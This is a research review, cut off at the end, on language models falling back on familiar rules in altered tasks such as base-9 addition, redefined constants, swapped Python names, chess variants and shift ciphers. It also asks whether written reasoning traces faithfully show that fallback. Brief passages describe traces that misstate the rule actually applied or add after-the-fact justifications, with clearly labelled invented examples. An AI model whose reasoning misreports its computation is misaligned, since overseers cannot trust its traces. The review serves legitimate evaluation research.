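# When language models fall back on familiar rules in changed-rule tasks, and whether their written reasoning shows it

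## What a changed-rule task tests and what counts as falling back

A changed-rule task is a familiar task with one of its rules altered. For example, a researcher might ask a language model to add two-digit numbers, which it does well, but specify in the prompt that the numbers are in base 9. Other examples are chess with the knights and bishops swapped, and a programming language in which the plus sign means subtraction. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven such tasks for *Reasoning or Reciting?* and called them counterfactual, a term that much of the literature still uses.

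A changed-rule task is meant to distinguish a general procedure from habits that work only under the usual rule. A model could score highly on ordinary decimal addition with either one, but in another base the decimal habits give wrong answers. The stated rule is the altered rule set by the prompt, and the default rule is the usual one, which dominates the models' training text. Reversion means applying the default rule where the task required the stated one.

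### One sum in base 9

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and the second column counts nines instead of tens. When we add 25 and 36, the units column is 5 + 6, or eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so we write 2 and carry 1. The next column is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 62. In decimal, the same numerals add up to 61.

The answer 61 contains only legal base-9 digits, so a reader has to redo the sum to catch the error. With 24 + 35, the default answer would be 59, which is visibly wrong because base 9 has no digit 9.

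A diagnostic item is a test item on which the two rules give different answers, as they do here. The sum 12 + 23 is not diagnostic, because it is 35 in both base 10 and base 9. The two kinds of addition differ only when some column reaches nine, so a model that ignored the words "base 9" would get full marks on a test made of sums like 12 + 23. Other tasks have the same problem. If a prompt puts addition before multiplication, 2 + 3 × 4 becomes 20 instead of 14, but 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 whatever the order.

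The base-9 sum serves here because anyone can check it by hand. It is an illustration, and current models need not fail it.

### Why the usual rule has a pull

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text, mostly from the Internet. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that this training should affect the model's behavior even when people use it for something quite different, such as arithmetic. One reason they gave is that networks generally do better at a task the more examples of it their training data contains, and decimal sums are far more common than base-9 sums.

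The rest of the argument is about the answer itself, and it uses Bayes' rule. Finding the most probable output for a given input amounts to maximising

P(input | output) × P(output).

In a task with exactly one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so it shouldn't matter how common an answer is in general. But a trained network only estimates these factors. If it estimates the first factor as slightly above zero for a wrong answer, the second factor also matters, and it favours common answers.

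The argument carries over to the sum if "25 + 36" is held fixed and the words "base 9" count as the evidence:

P(answer | sum, "base 9") ∝ P("base 9" | sum, answer) × P(answer | sum).

A small error in the model's estimates can be enough to make it favor the default answer, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that, with no base mentioned, 61 follows this sum with probability 0.99 and 62 with probability 0.001. Suppose also that the model estimates the probability of seeing the words "base 9" as 0.5 when the answer is 62 and 0.001 when it is 61, although the second estimate should be zero. Multiplying the probabilities for each answer gives 0.0005 for 62 and 0.00099 for 61, so the model favors 61, the default answer, by about two to one. If the faulty estimate were 0.0001 instead, the model would favor 62 by about five to one.

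McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem a model is trained to solve, and so the errors we should expect it to make. They do not assume that the model carries out the calculation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) states the general expectation that models will produce probable text more accurately than improbable text, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant.

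Language models are also no longer trained only to predict the next word. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipe for models that reason at length: further training on worked solutions, often followed by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Rewarding right answers may well make a model less likely to fall back on the default. The further training may also create new habits, since most problems in the training data come with only one or a few worked solutions, and Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model then comes to use only some of the valid methods. The theory predicts the direction of the errors but not their size, which has to be measured by experiment.

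### Lower accuracy is not yet reversion

If a model does worse in base 9 than in base 10, falling back on the default rule is only one of several possible causes. When the correct base-9 answer is 62, an accuracy score counts 61 and 63 as equally wrong, although decimal addition explains only 61.

A fall in accuracy under a changed rule does not by itself show that a model fell back on the familiar one. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), which changes the order of arithmetical operations, counts a large enough fall as confirmation that models recite memorised knowledge instead of reasoning from the new premise. But accuracy would also fall if models tried to follow the new rule and made more slips than usual because the procedure was unpractised. The wrong answers themselves distinguish the two cases, so this report counts a wrong answer as reversion only if the default rule explains it.

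A single answer that matches the default rule's does not prove that the model used that rule. In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, while the default base-10 answer is 61, so a model that used base 9 but miscounted by one could also give 61. Looking at many items can separate the two explanations. Unless miscounts tend to be low for some reason, they should give answers one too high about as often as one too low, so a marked surplus of default answers suggests that the model used base 10. Using a base further from ten also helps. In base 8 the same sum is 63, which is two away from the default answer.

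### What the written steps can look like

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before the final answer, because the prompt asks for them or because training encouraged it. A reader can use the trace to examine more than whether the answer matches the default rule. All the traces below are invented.

In an announced override, the trace openly sets the stated rule aside or reinterprets it:

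> *Invented trace.* The question mentions base 9, but these look like ordinary numbers, so the intended sum is probably the usual one. 25 + 36 = 61. Answer: 61.

A reader may disagree with the choice but can see that there was one. A silent reversion arrives at the same answer with default-rule steps presented as applications of the stated rule:

> *This trace is invented.* In base 9, 5 + 6 = 11, so I write 1 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 61.

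The trace falls back on base 10 when it splits eleven into a ten and a one. The step before that, "5 + 6 = 11", is harmless if 11 is just the ordinary way of writing eleven, because a correct trace could begin the same way and continue "which is 9 + 2, write 2, carry 1". The phrase "in base 9" doesn't help a reader spot the error and may even reassure one who is skimming.

The steps can also be right and the answer wrong:

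> *Invented trace.* In base 9, 5 + 6 = 12, write 2, carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which gives 62. Answer: 61.

This is an answer–trace mismatch. The default rule would explain the 61, but no step shows that rule at work, and a copying error would explain it too. An ordinary slip is different again:

> *Invented trace.* In base 9, 5 + 6 = 13, write 3, carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. Answer: 63.

The addition is faulty, but it is faulty base-9 addition, and decimal habit does not lead to 63. This is no reversion.

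The closest term in the literature for reversion is "semantic override", from *When Models Ignore Definitions* by Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026). They define it as ignoring an explicit local redefinition and using the canonical meaning, and they distinguish it from other errors, such as dropping a constraint partway through or answering a different question. Their term covers both an answer that openly rejects a redefinition and one that silently ignores it. This report uses separate terms for the two because they are very different situations for someone who has to rely on the trace.

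### The legitimate detour

Base-10 steps in a trace do not by themselves show reversion. A perfectly good way to add in base 9 is to leave it and come back:

> *Invented trace.* 25 in base 9 is 2 × 9 + 5 = 23. 36 in base 9 is 3 × 9 + 6 = 33. 23 + 33 = 56. And 56 = 6 × 9 + 2, so the answer in base 9 is 62.

Most of the arithmetic here is decimal, but it all follows the stated rule because the conversions into and out of decimal respect base 9. Wu and colleagues describe a similar route in music, where a player asked for a note of a tune in an unusual key may recall it in the familiar key and then transpose. They add that relying on such a route may itself be a sign of attachment to the familiar version. That is a fair point about what the model has learned, but using the route does not make the answer wrong and is not reversion.

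Detours through decimal produce errors of their own. A trace that stops too early ends with 56, the correct total in the wrong notation. A trace that skips the first conversion adds 25 and 36 as decimals to get 61, then converts 61 into base 9 and answers 67. The default rule explains that 67, since the model read the numerals as decimal, but a scorer who searched only for 61 would miss it. The test for a trace is therefore whether each number keeps the value that base 9 gives it, not whether the word "decimal" appears or the intermediate sums look familiar.

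### Why a trace need not report what produced the answer

This report has so far assumed that the traces are accurate. A trace is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer. Under the common definition, which *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes from Jacovi and Goldberg, a faithful interpretation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". The way a model generates text does not guarantee that its trace will be faithful.

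*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the faithful case as one in which information runs from the prompt to the trace and from the trace to the answer. But the prompt is still available when the model writes its answer, so information can also pass directly from the prompt to the answer. In the mismatch above, the model could have produced 61 directly from "25 + 36", without using the column-by-column work.

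Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, connect this to how the networks are built. A model processes information in many components at once, while a trace is a single sequence of steps. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might at the same time recall 12 × 12, run a procedure and match the question to similar ones, but the trace would normally contain only one of these. They count a trace as faithful only if the answer depends on its steps and no critical cause is missing. They also want the reasoning to be sound, but less strictly, because a trace can accurately report bad reasoning.

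That last allowance matters for silent reversion, because a trace can revert silently and still be faithful about its steps. If "write 1, carry 1" is what led to 61, the trace is an accurate record of the computation, wrongly labelled as base 9. Readers can find the reversion by checking the carrying, but they will miss it if they trust the label. An announced override may be less faithful, because 61 could already have been the likely answer before the model added the remark about "ordinary numbers" as a justification.

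One can test whether the answer depends on a step in the trace by editing that step, for example by changing "write 1" to "write 2", and letting the model continue. If the answer stays at 61, it probably didn't depend on that step. But as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer may change for that reason alone.

A more favourable view of traces is that a model may need the written steps to solve hard problems, which would make them part of the computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal by Levy and colleagues that a trace is best considered an "externalized computational state" and not a message to a reader. For example, the carried 1 in addition is written down for use in the next column. If this view is right, a trace deserves more trust on a long sum than on 25 + 36, which a model could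 answer without writing anything.

### Three explanations of a wrong answer

If the answer is anything other than 62, such as 61 or 63, the model may have missed the rule, taken it in but not applied it, or applied it and made a mistake.

Failure to understand the rule can look exactly like silent reversion, so it needs to be ruled out early. A model that took "base 9" to mean "the digits go up to 9" would carry at ten, write that it was working in base 9, and answer 61. A comprehension check, which is a simpler question about the same rule, catches this. Wu and colleagues asked for the number that comes after a given one. In base 9 the number after 18 is 20, but the confused model would answer 19. Passing the check shows that the wording of the prompt can convey the rule, but not that the model used the rule in any particular sum.

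The check also needs diagnostic items, because a model can misread a task and still answer correctly. With 12 + 23, for example, a model that misread the base would still answer 35 and pass. For this reason, *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026) scores how a model interprets a task separately from how it carries the task out.

If the model passes the comprehension check, the pattern of its errors can help show whether it ignored the rule or misapplied it. A model that ignores the rule should tend to give the default answer when it is wrong, while one that misapplies it should give varied wrong answers, such as 63 after a miscount or 52 after a forgotten carry, and make more errors as the amount of work grows. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) call this second pattern noisy reasoning, in which every operation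 has some chance of going wrong. They contrast it with memorisation, which predicts high scores on the common versions of a task regardless of difficulty. A model can show both patterns at once.

The trace can also show where an error first occurs. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), a study of models that predict what a program will do, annotators mark the first statement at which a trace departs from the program's real behaviour. For the base-9 sum, that statement would be "write 1" in the silent reversion and "5 + 6 = 13" in the slip. The mismatch has no faulty step before the final line.

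*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) sorts failures in a similar way for a related problem, conflicting instructions of different rank. In its first category, the trace omits or misstates a relevant instruction. In the second, the trace includes the instructions but contains the wrong conclusion about which should prevail. In the third, that conclusion is right but the response doesn't follow it. An announced override resembles the second category, and a mismatch resembles the third. Silent reversion fits less well, because the trace states that base 9 applies and contains no argument against it, yet the steps depart from it. An annotator who looked only for a statement of the right rule would find one and miss the departure.

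## 2022 to 2023: Changed rules scored by final answers

The first tests of changed rules produced almost no written reasoning to examine. Researchers recorded which answer a model gave, or only which of two answers it rated as more probable, and drew their conclusions from the scores. Newer models have long since replaced the ones they tested, so the scores are of historical interest only and aren't evidence of what current systems can do.

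### Redefining π

In 2022 a group of researchers held the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues reported in *Inverse Scaling* (2023) that 11 of the 99 submissions won prizes. One winner was Redefine, submitted by Xudong Shen. A typical prompt reads "Redefine π as 462" and then asks for the first digit of π. The correct answer is 4, but a model that falls back on the usual value of π would answer 3.

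Redefine has 1,244 items. Crowd workers answered a random sample of them and agreed with the intended answer every time, so the instruction was clear enough to people. The organisers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the two options, "4" and "3", and took the more probable one as its answer, so the models wrote nothing.

With only two options, every wrong answer is the default answer. But a model that guesses will also pick the default half the time, so only a score clearly below 50% shows reversion to the usual meaning.

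The organisers tested several series of models, each a single design built in several sizes. The largest models took more than 100,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest. In every series the largest model did worse on Redefine than the smallest, though scores fluctuated at the sizes in between. The smallest models all scored above chance, but in more than half of the series the largest model scored at or below chance. These included the two series with the largest models, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM.

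McKenzie and colleagues attribute this to a strong prior. When the prompt conflicted with their training, the larger models seemed to rely more on the training. This fits the calculation by McCoy and colleagues in the previous section.

The smallest models may have scored well without understanding the redefinition, though. The digit 4 appears in the prompt just before the question, at the start of 462, so a small model that tends to repeat what it has just read could choose 4 for that reason alone. If so, the larger models lost a habit that happened to produce the right answer, rather than an ability to follow new rules.

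### Swapping two Python functions

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took the same idea to programming. In the language Python, `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it, but one line is enough to exchange the two names:

`len, print = print, len`

After that line, a programmer has to write `len(print(x))` to print the length of x. The usual `print(len(x))` would display x and then crash, because `len` now returns `None`, which has no length.

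The researchers collected 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub. For each one, they picked two built-in Python functions and wrote a line that swapped their names. They gave the model this line, the opening line of the function and a short description of what the function does. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to two completions. One was the original code, which ignores the swap, and the other was the same code with the two names exchanged.

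Every model preferred the original code every time, so accuracy was zero. Random guessing would have got about 500 of the 1,000 right, so confusion can't explain the result. But the original code came from popular public repositories, and the models may have seen those functions in training. Their preference could reflect memory of the functions, a habit about what `print` means, or both, and the design does not separate the two.

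Accuracy was already zero, so "worse with size" here means that the larger models favoured the wrong code more strongly. This happened in two families trained mainly on ordinary text, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT, where the correlation between size and loss (both on a logarithmic scale) was 0.97 and 0.94 respectively. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had only a few sizes to compare in each family. The CodeGen models, trained on code, were about equally bad at every size. OpenAI's Codex improved with size, but there were only two Codex models.

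Chat models did not provide the probabilities this method needs, so the researchers showed them both versions of the program and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10 to 18% of the time, with the larger one doing better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so less than 4% of the time. These scores are again far below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the models were following the default meaning rather than making random errors.

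### Did larger models really do worse?

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) responded to the contest before its organisers had published their full paper. It tested PaLM models of up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on the eleven winning tasks. The largest model was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four, including Redefine.

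Wei and colleagues suggested, without testing it, that such tasks contain an easier "distractor task". In their explanation, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task and so answer wrongly, and the largest models can ignore it. For Redefine, the distractor task would be recalling the usual meaning, and even PaLM would be below the size at which accuracy starts to rise.

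Changing the prompt helped a little. With one solved example in the prompt, Redefine scores stayed flat as model size increased, instead of falling. The researchers also tried an example with written reasoning. It asked for the first digit of "998+109" treated as text, which is 9. Someone who did the sum would get 1107 and answer 1. The example with reasoning raised the largest model's score by about six percentage points over the plain example. Scores now rose with model size, but partly because the smaller models did worse when they had to write out steps.

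*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) returned to redefinition with 19 newer models and a better way of scoring. It redefined units of measure and fifteen constants, such as π and the speed of light. Some constants got a new value that was close to the real one (π = 4.5), far from it (500) or absurd (−10). Others took the value of another constant. The questions ranged from giving the first digit of π, to "What is π multiplied by 3?", to problems such as calculating the surface area of the Earth.

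They counted "anchored" answers separately from other errors. An anchored answer would have been right before the redefinition but is wrong after it, which is almost the same as this report's definition of reversion. The table gives their results for the hardest questions when a constant took the value of a very different one (for instance, π became Planck's constant). They published percentages, which are converted here to counts out of fifteen.

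| Model | Correct with no redefinition | Anchored, answer written freely | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10 | 7 | 11 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 11 | 10 |

The larger models gave more default answers in both families when they wrote freely. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because a model can only give the default answer if it can answer the question under the ordinary rules, and Llama 8B could do so for just eight of these questions. Even so, the largest Llama model gave eight default answers and could ordinarily get eleven right, a much higher proportion than for the two smaller Llama models. Oddly, Mistral Large gave the ordinary answer eleven times when told to use a different value, but eight times when simply asked. With fifteen questions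 per cell, a difference of two or three may be noise.

The easiest questions, which are mostly first-digit questions close to the original Redefine example, show no such trend when a constant is given an absurd value and the model answers in free form. In that setting, the three Llama models gave zero, one and zero anchored answers, from smallest to largest, and the three Mistral models gave five each. Stringli and colleagues also found that on easy and medium questions, models that knew more of the ordinary answers were generally no more likely to anchor, and often less likely. Knowing more was linked to more anchoring on the hard questions, most strongly when constants were swapped.

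Some of the hard questions are also ambiguous. If a prompt redefines π as 500 and asks for the surface area of the Earth, it is not obvious that the answer should change, because the Earth stays the same size whatever number the symbol π stands for. A model that gives the real area may have failed to apply the new definition, or it may have treated the question as one about the actual planet. A question that asks for π multiplied by 3 does not have this ambiguity.

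The claim that larger models revert more still held on Redefine after the reply that reported U-shaped scaling, but it did not hold in general. Larger models reverted more in some model families and on some kinds of question, partly because they know more default answers.

### A task and its world

The most influential of these early studies is the one by Wu and colleagues, from which the base-9 sums of the previous section come. They describe a task as a function

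f_w : X → Y,

which turns an input x into an output y under a "world" w. The world is the set of conditions that the task takes for granted. If f is addition and x is "25 + 36", then f_w(x) is 61 when w is base 10 and 62 when w is base 9. The default rule holds in the default world and the stated rule in a counterfactual one.

The model's own version of the function is

h(f, w, x) = argmax over y′ of P(y′ | prompt for f and x, prompt for w),

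or in words, the output the model finds most probable given a description of the problem and a description of the world. The researchers compared the accuracy of h in the two worlds. If f_w is about equally hard in both, they argued, a gap between the scores shows that the model's skill is fitted to the default world.

The comprehension check tests whether the model understood the description of w. The model gets the same description as in the main task but evaluates a much simpler function, g_w, on an input x′ chosen so that g gives different outputs in the two worlds.

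The table lists the eleven tasks with the scores of GPT-4, the strongest of the four models tested. The scores are percentages from prompts with an instruction to think step by step, except for writing code, where the researchers gave no such instruction. Where a changed rule had several versions, the table gives the range of scores.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
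|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 82.5 | 40.5 | 78.1 |
| Finding a sentence's subject and verb | English in another word order | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contrary to common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
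| Placing objects in a room | Compass directions reassigned | 98.0 | 9.0–71.0 | 100 |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down or rotated | 86.0 | 47.0–52.0 | 87.0–99.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | Strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100 |
| Recalling a note of a tune | Another key | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging chess openings | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One attribute follows a new rule | 100 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

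GPT-4 did worse under every changed rule, by very different amounts, but still did better than guessing on most of the tasks. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also found that a model's score under the usual rule was generally a good guide to its score under the changed one.

Placing objects in a room was an exception. With step-by-step prompts, GPT-4 scored highest under the usual directions, at 98%, but fell to 23% when east and west were swapped. Google's PaLM-2 fell only from 84% to 80%. The researchers compared this with the inverse scaling results, in which stronger models rely more on what they learned. They could not test the comparison properly because none of the companies had disclosed its model's size.

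### Addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16

For each base the researchers drew 1,000 two-digit sums. Outside base 10 they kept only sums that come out differently in decimal, so every item was diagnostic. A model that ignored the stated base and always added in decimal would score exactly zero. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Steps requested | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
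|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | No | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 12.6 | 9.8 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 17.7 |
| Claude | No | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| Claude | Yes | 1.4 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| PaLM-2 | No | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |
| PaLM-2 | Yes | 1.1 | 0.6 | 82.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

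All four models could add in decimal almost perfectly, at least without steps. In base 9 the best score was 38.6%.

The comprehension check had 200 items per base, each asking for the number after a given one. In half of them, the given number ended in the base's highest digit, so the model had to carry. In the other half it ended in 0, to test whether the model carried only when needed. Those items have the same answer in base 9 as in base 10 (the number after 20 is 21 in both), so a model that ignored the base entirely would score 50%. In base 9, Claude scored 47.5% and PaLM-2 scored 53.5%. Their near-zero scores on the sums may simply mean that they had not understood the rule.

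GPT-4 scored 90% on the same check. Even if all its mistakes were in the half of the items that requires carrying, it got 80% of that half right. So it could usually count correctly in base 9, but it added correctly less than 40% of the time.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. It raised GPT-4's scores in bases 9, 11 and 16 but cut its base-8 score from 82.3% to 60.2%. It also reduced Claude's and PaLM-2's base-16 scores almost to zero. Wu and colleagues guessed that a model told to think step by step may treat an easy problem as a hard one, or that it may have memorised answers without knowing how to derive them, so that spelling out the derivation introduces mistakes. The written steps could have helped to decide between these explanations, but the published scores are based only on the final answers.

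### How many wrong sums were decimal sums?

Neither the paper nor its appendices report how many of the base-9 errors equal the base-10 sum, but the researchers released the models' responses with their code, so a reader could count these errors.

GPT-4 answered 61.4% of the base-9 sums wrongly when it wrote out steps, so it could have reverted to base 10 on at most that share, and possibly on none. The study shows a gap in accuracy, which suggests reversion but doesn't prove it.

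GPT-4's results on longer numbers indicate that reversion to decimal is unlikely to explain all of its errors. If it had used decimal on a fixed share of the sums and added flawlessly in the stated base on the rest, its score would have stayed the same however long the numbers were. Between two-digit and four-digit numbers, its score fell from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9 and from 74.0% to 9.1% in base 16. Either GPT-4 made mistakes adding columns in the unfamiliar base, which is the noisy reasoning that Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy described, or it fell back on decimal more often as the sums got longer.

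In base 10 the score fell only from 98.2% to 83.4%. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign of memorisation, since a remembered answer is no harder to recall when the numbers are longer. That seems doubtful for four-digit sums, because there are about 81 million of them. A well-practised method of carrying digits would explain the slower fall just as well.

### Knights on c1 and f1

In ordinary chess, White's knights start on b1 and g1, and its bishops on c1 and f1. A knight moves two squares in one direction and one square to the side, and it can jump over other pieces. The knight on g1 can therefore open the game by moving to f3, written Nf3.

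If the knights and bishops swap starting squares, White's knights start on c1 and f1. On the first move, the knight on c1 can go to b3 or d3, and the knight on f1 can go to e3 or g3. Ng3 is therefore legal and Nf3 is illegal. Under the usual rules the reverse is true, so anyone who forgets the swap will misjudge both moves.

Wu and colleagues gave the models 400 openings of four moves, two by each side, and asked whether each was legal. Half were legal only in ordinary chess and half only after the swap. For the comprehension check, the models had to name the starting squares of the knights and bishops.

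GPT-4 named the squares correctly every time. When it wrote out steps, it judged 87.8% of the openings correctly under the usual rules. After the swap, it judged 53.6% correctly with steps and 50.0% without. This is the study's clearest case of a model that could state the new rule but not use it. We can learn little from the other three models, because they scored no better than about 60% even at ordinary chess.

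A score of 53.6% may not rule out wholesale reversion. A model that used the ordinary squares throughout would be wrong nearly every time if every opening changed its status after the swap, but the sample prompts in the appendix suggest that some openings don't. In the ordinary version, the opening is 1. e4 e6 2. Be2 Bc5. In the changed version, it becomes 1. e4 e6 2. Nfe2 Nc5, with the letters altered to match the pieces that now stand on those squares. This opening is illegal after the swap because a knight on f1 cannot go to e2. It is also illegal in ordinary chess, where there is no knight on the f-file and no black knight can reach c5, so "no" is the right answer under either rule.

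If the other openings follow the same pattern, a model that kept to the ordinary squares would answer "no" to most of the test and score about 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-4's score is consistent with either explanation, and only its written reasoning could show which squares it used.

### Houses that stayed upright

The drawing task comes closer to showing reversion. The researchers asked for a program that draws an object, such as a house, with a line above it, and then for one that draws the same picture upside down. The line served as the comprehension check. In several pictures, GPT-4 moved the line to the right place but left the object upright, so it applied the stated rule to the line and the default rule to the object in the same drawing.

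The scores also support this. The researchers turned each picture back before human judges scored it, and an object with a natural upright position counted as correct only if it was now the right way up. A house that GPT-4 had failed to rotate would therefore be marked wrong, but a ball would look the same either way. When GPT-4 was told to rotate the picture by 90 degrees, its score fell from 76.2% to 69.8% for objects without a natural upright position and from 93.1% to 21.3% for objects with one.

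This in effect compares diagnostic with non-diagnostic items, and most of the loss is in the diagnostic ones. If GPT-4 left objects upright, that would explain the pattern, but turning them the wrong way would also count as an error. Some of the loss was in drawing skill. Even when GPT-4 turned an object as told, it often drew it more crudely, and its unicorn was hard to recognise.

### Common and rare conditions

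The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closest to base 10. This held for all four models without written steps. With written steps, Claude was an exception, scoring 1.4% in base 8 and 4.0% in base 11. Among the altered guitar tunings, GPT-4 similarly did best with "drop D", the only one in the test that guitarists commonly use.

This supports the idea that frequency in the training text matters, which a later comparison of rare and common ciphers tests more directly. It doesn't show whether the errors were reversions. When a base is rare, a model has had less practice at the right procedure and is also more likely to fall back on decimal addition, and either would lower the score.

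The logic task gives more specific evidence of interference. Wu and colleagues used a statistical model to predict when a language model would answer correctly, based on which statements the language model treated as true. The language models did better when the premises were true in the real world, and when the conclusion's real-world truth matched the logically correct answer. The second result suggests that they sometimes evaluated the conclusion without using the premises.

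### What worked examples changed

The researchers then put up to sixteen worked sums into GPT-4's prompt. Each example showed how to add the columns in the stated base and explained the carrying. In base 8, a single example raised the score from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, the score rose from 38.6% to 48.1% with one example, 79.7% with four and 88.4% with sixteen. In base 11, the score fell from 56.5% to 25.7% with one example, then rose to 86.9% with more. In base 16, it fell from 74.0% to 49.1% with one example, then rose to 88.7%. Wu and colleagues suspected that the letters used as extra digits in bases 11 and 16 caused the initial fall.

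One demonstration brought GPT-4's base-8 score close to its decimal score, so it could evidently add in base 8. Its earlier failures must have come largely from choosing or carrying out the wrong steps. In the other three bases, it still scored more than ten points below its decimal score after sixteen demonstrations, and the gains were levelling off.

However, the examples both teach the procedure and make it harder to overlook which base applies, so a rise in accuracy could come from fewer mistakes in the procedure or from fewer reversions to the familiar base.

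### Objections and replies

Wu and colleagues conceded that the changed tasks may simply be harder. Base 11 has one more digit than base 10, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer to write on average. They tried to choose variants of equal difficulty, but noted that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist. Still, GPT-4 did far better in base 16 than in base 9, even though base 16 has six more digits than base 10. This kind of difficulty can't explain the results by itself, though it may well add to the gap in other tasks, such as recalling a tune in an unusual key.

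They also considered errors in the opposite direction, which would make the models look more flexible than they are. The training text probably contains some base-9 sums and upside-down drawings. In the logic task, a model could translate the odd premises into ordinary ones, solve the problem and translate the answer back.

People might also do worse under changed rules. The researchers did not test people on these tasks, but they hypothesised that people would do worse if they had to answer quickly, though not if they had ample time to think and revise. They borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what someone is able to do, and performance, which is what they manage on a given occasion. They added that human behaviour is not the standard that matters for a language model anyway. That seems right for reversion, which is judged by whether the answer follows the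 rule in the prompt.

The researchers granted that nobody could rule out a better prompt closing the gap, but they thought it unlikely because the gap appeared in eleven tasks with different prompts and persisted with both step-by-step instructions and worked examples. However, with sixteen examples GPT-4 scored 99.9% in both base 8 and base 10, so a better prompt did close the gap for one of the four changed bases.

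The last objection is that the result is trivial, because a model will naturally do better on the version of a task it has seen most often. Wu and colleagues replied that an ideal learner would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base, much as physicists can work out what would happen in a universe with different laws. The objection is fair in that the direction of the effect was easy to predict, but its size was less predictable. A model that scored 100% in base 10, and could usually say which number comes next in base 9, got more than three-quarters of its base-9 sums wrong when it answered without writing out steps.

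## 2023 to 2024: Shift ciphers and the first comparison of written steps with answers

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. With a shift of 12, C becomes O, A becomes M and T becomes F, so CAT becomes OMF. To decode it, we move each letter back 12 places. Each letter is a separate step, so anyone can check a written solution letter by letter and compare it with the final answer.

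The most familiar shift is 13, known as rot-13, which people on online forums use to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A model that decoded OMF with 13 instead of 12 would get BZS, with every letter one place too early. A silent reversion could look like this:

> *Invented trace.* The shift is 12, so each letter moves back 12 places. O becomes B, M becomes Z, and F becomes S. The original text is BZS.

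Every letter here is a diagnostic item, because shifts of 12 and 13 always give different letters. Counting the places from the original letter to a wrong one also shows which shift would have produced it. For example, going from O to B takes 13 places. A letter picked at random from the 25 wrong ones has a 1 in 25 chance of matching a shift of 13. But 13 isn't the only familiar shift. Tutorials often use 1, the simplest, or 3, the shift Julius Caesar used, so a model could fall back on any of the three.

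Shift ciphers also separate how hard a rule is from how familiar it is. To decode a shift of n, we can go n places back or 26 − n places forward, so the shortest route has

min(n, 26 − n)

places. That is one place for shifts of 1 and 25, and 13 places for a shift of 13, the longest of all. A model that counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips should therefore do worst at 13, while a model that relies on what it has often seen should do best there.

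### Good at 1, 3 and 13

McCoy and colleagues used this task in 2023 to test their argument that models favour common tasks and common answers. They encoded 100 sentences from a news site with each of the 25 shifts. In the prompt, they told the model which shift was used, gave it one sentence with its encoded version, and asked it to decode another sentence. They didn't ask for written steps.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences correctly at a shift of 1, 76% at 3 and about 50% at 13. At each of the other 22 shifts it scored below 3%. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at 13 and zero at every other shift. GPT-4's 2% at a shift of 2 is the hardest result to explain by difficulty, since moving each letter back two places should be no harder than moving it back three.

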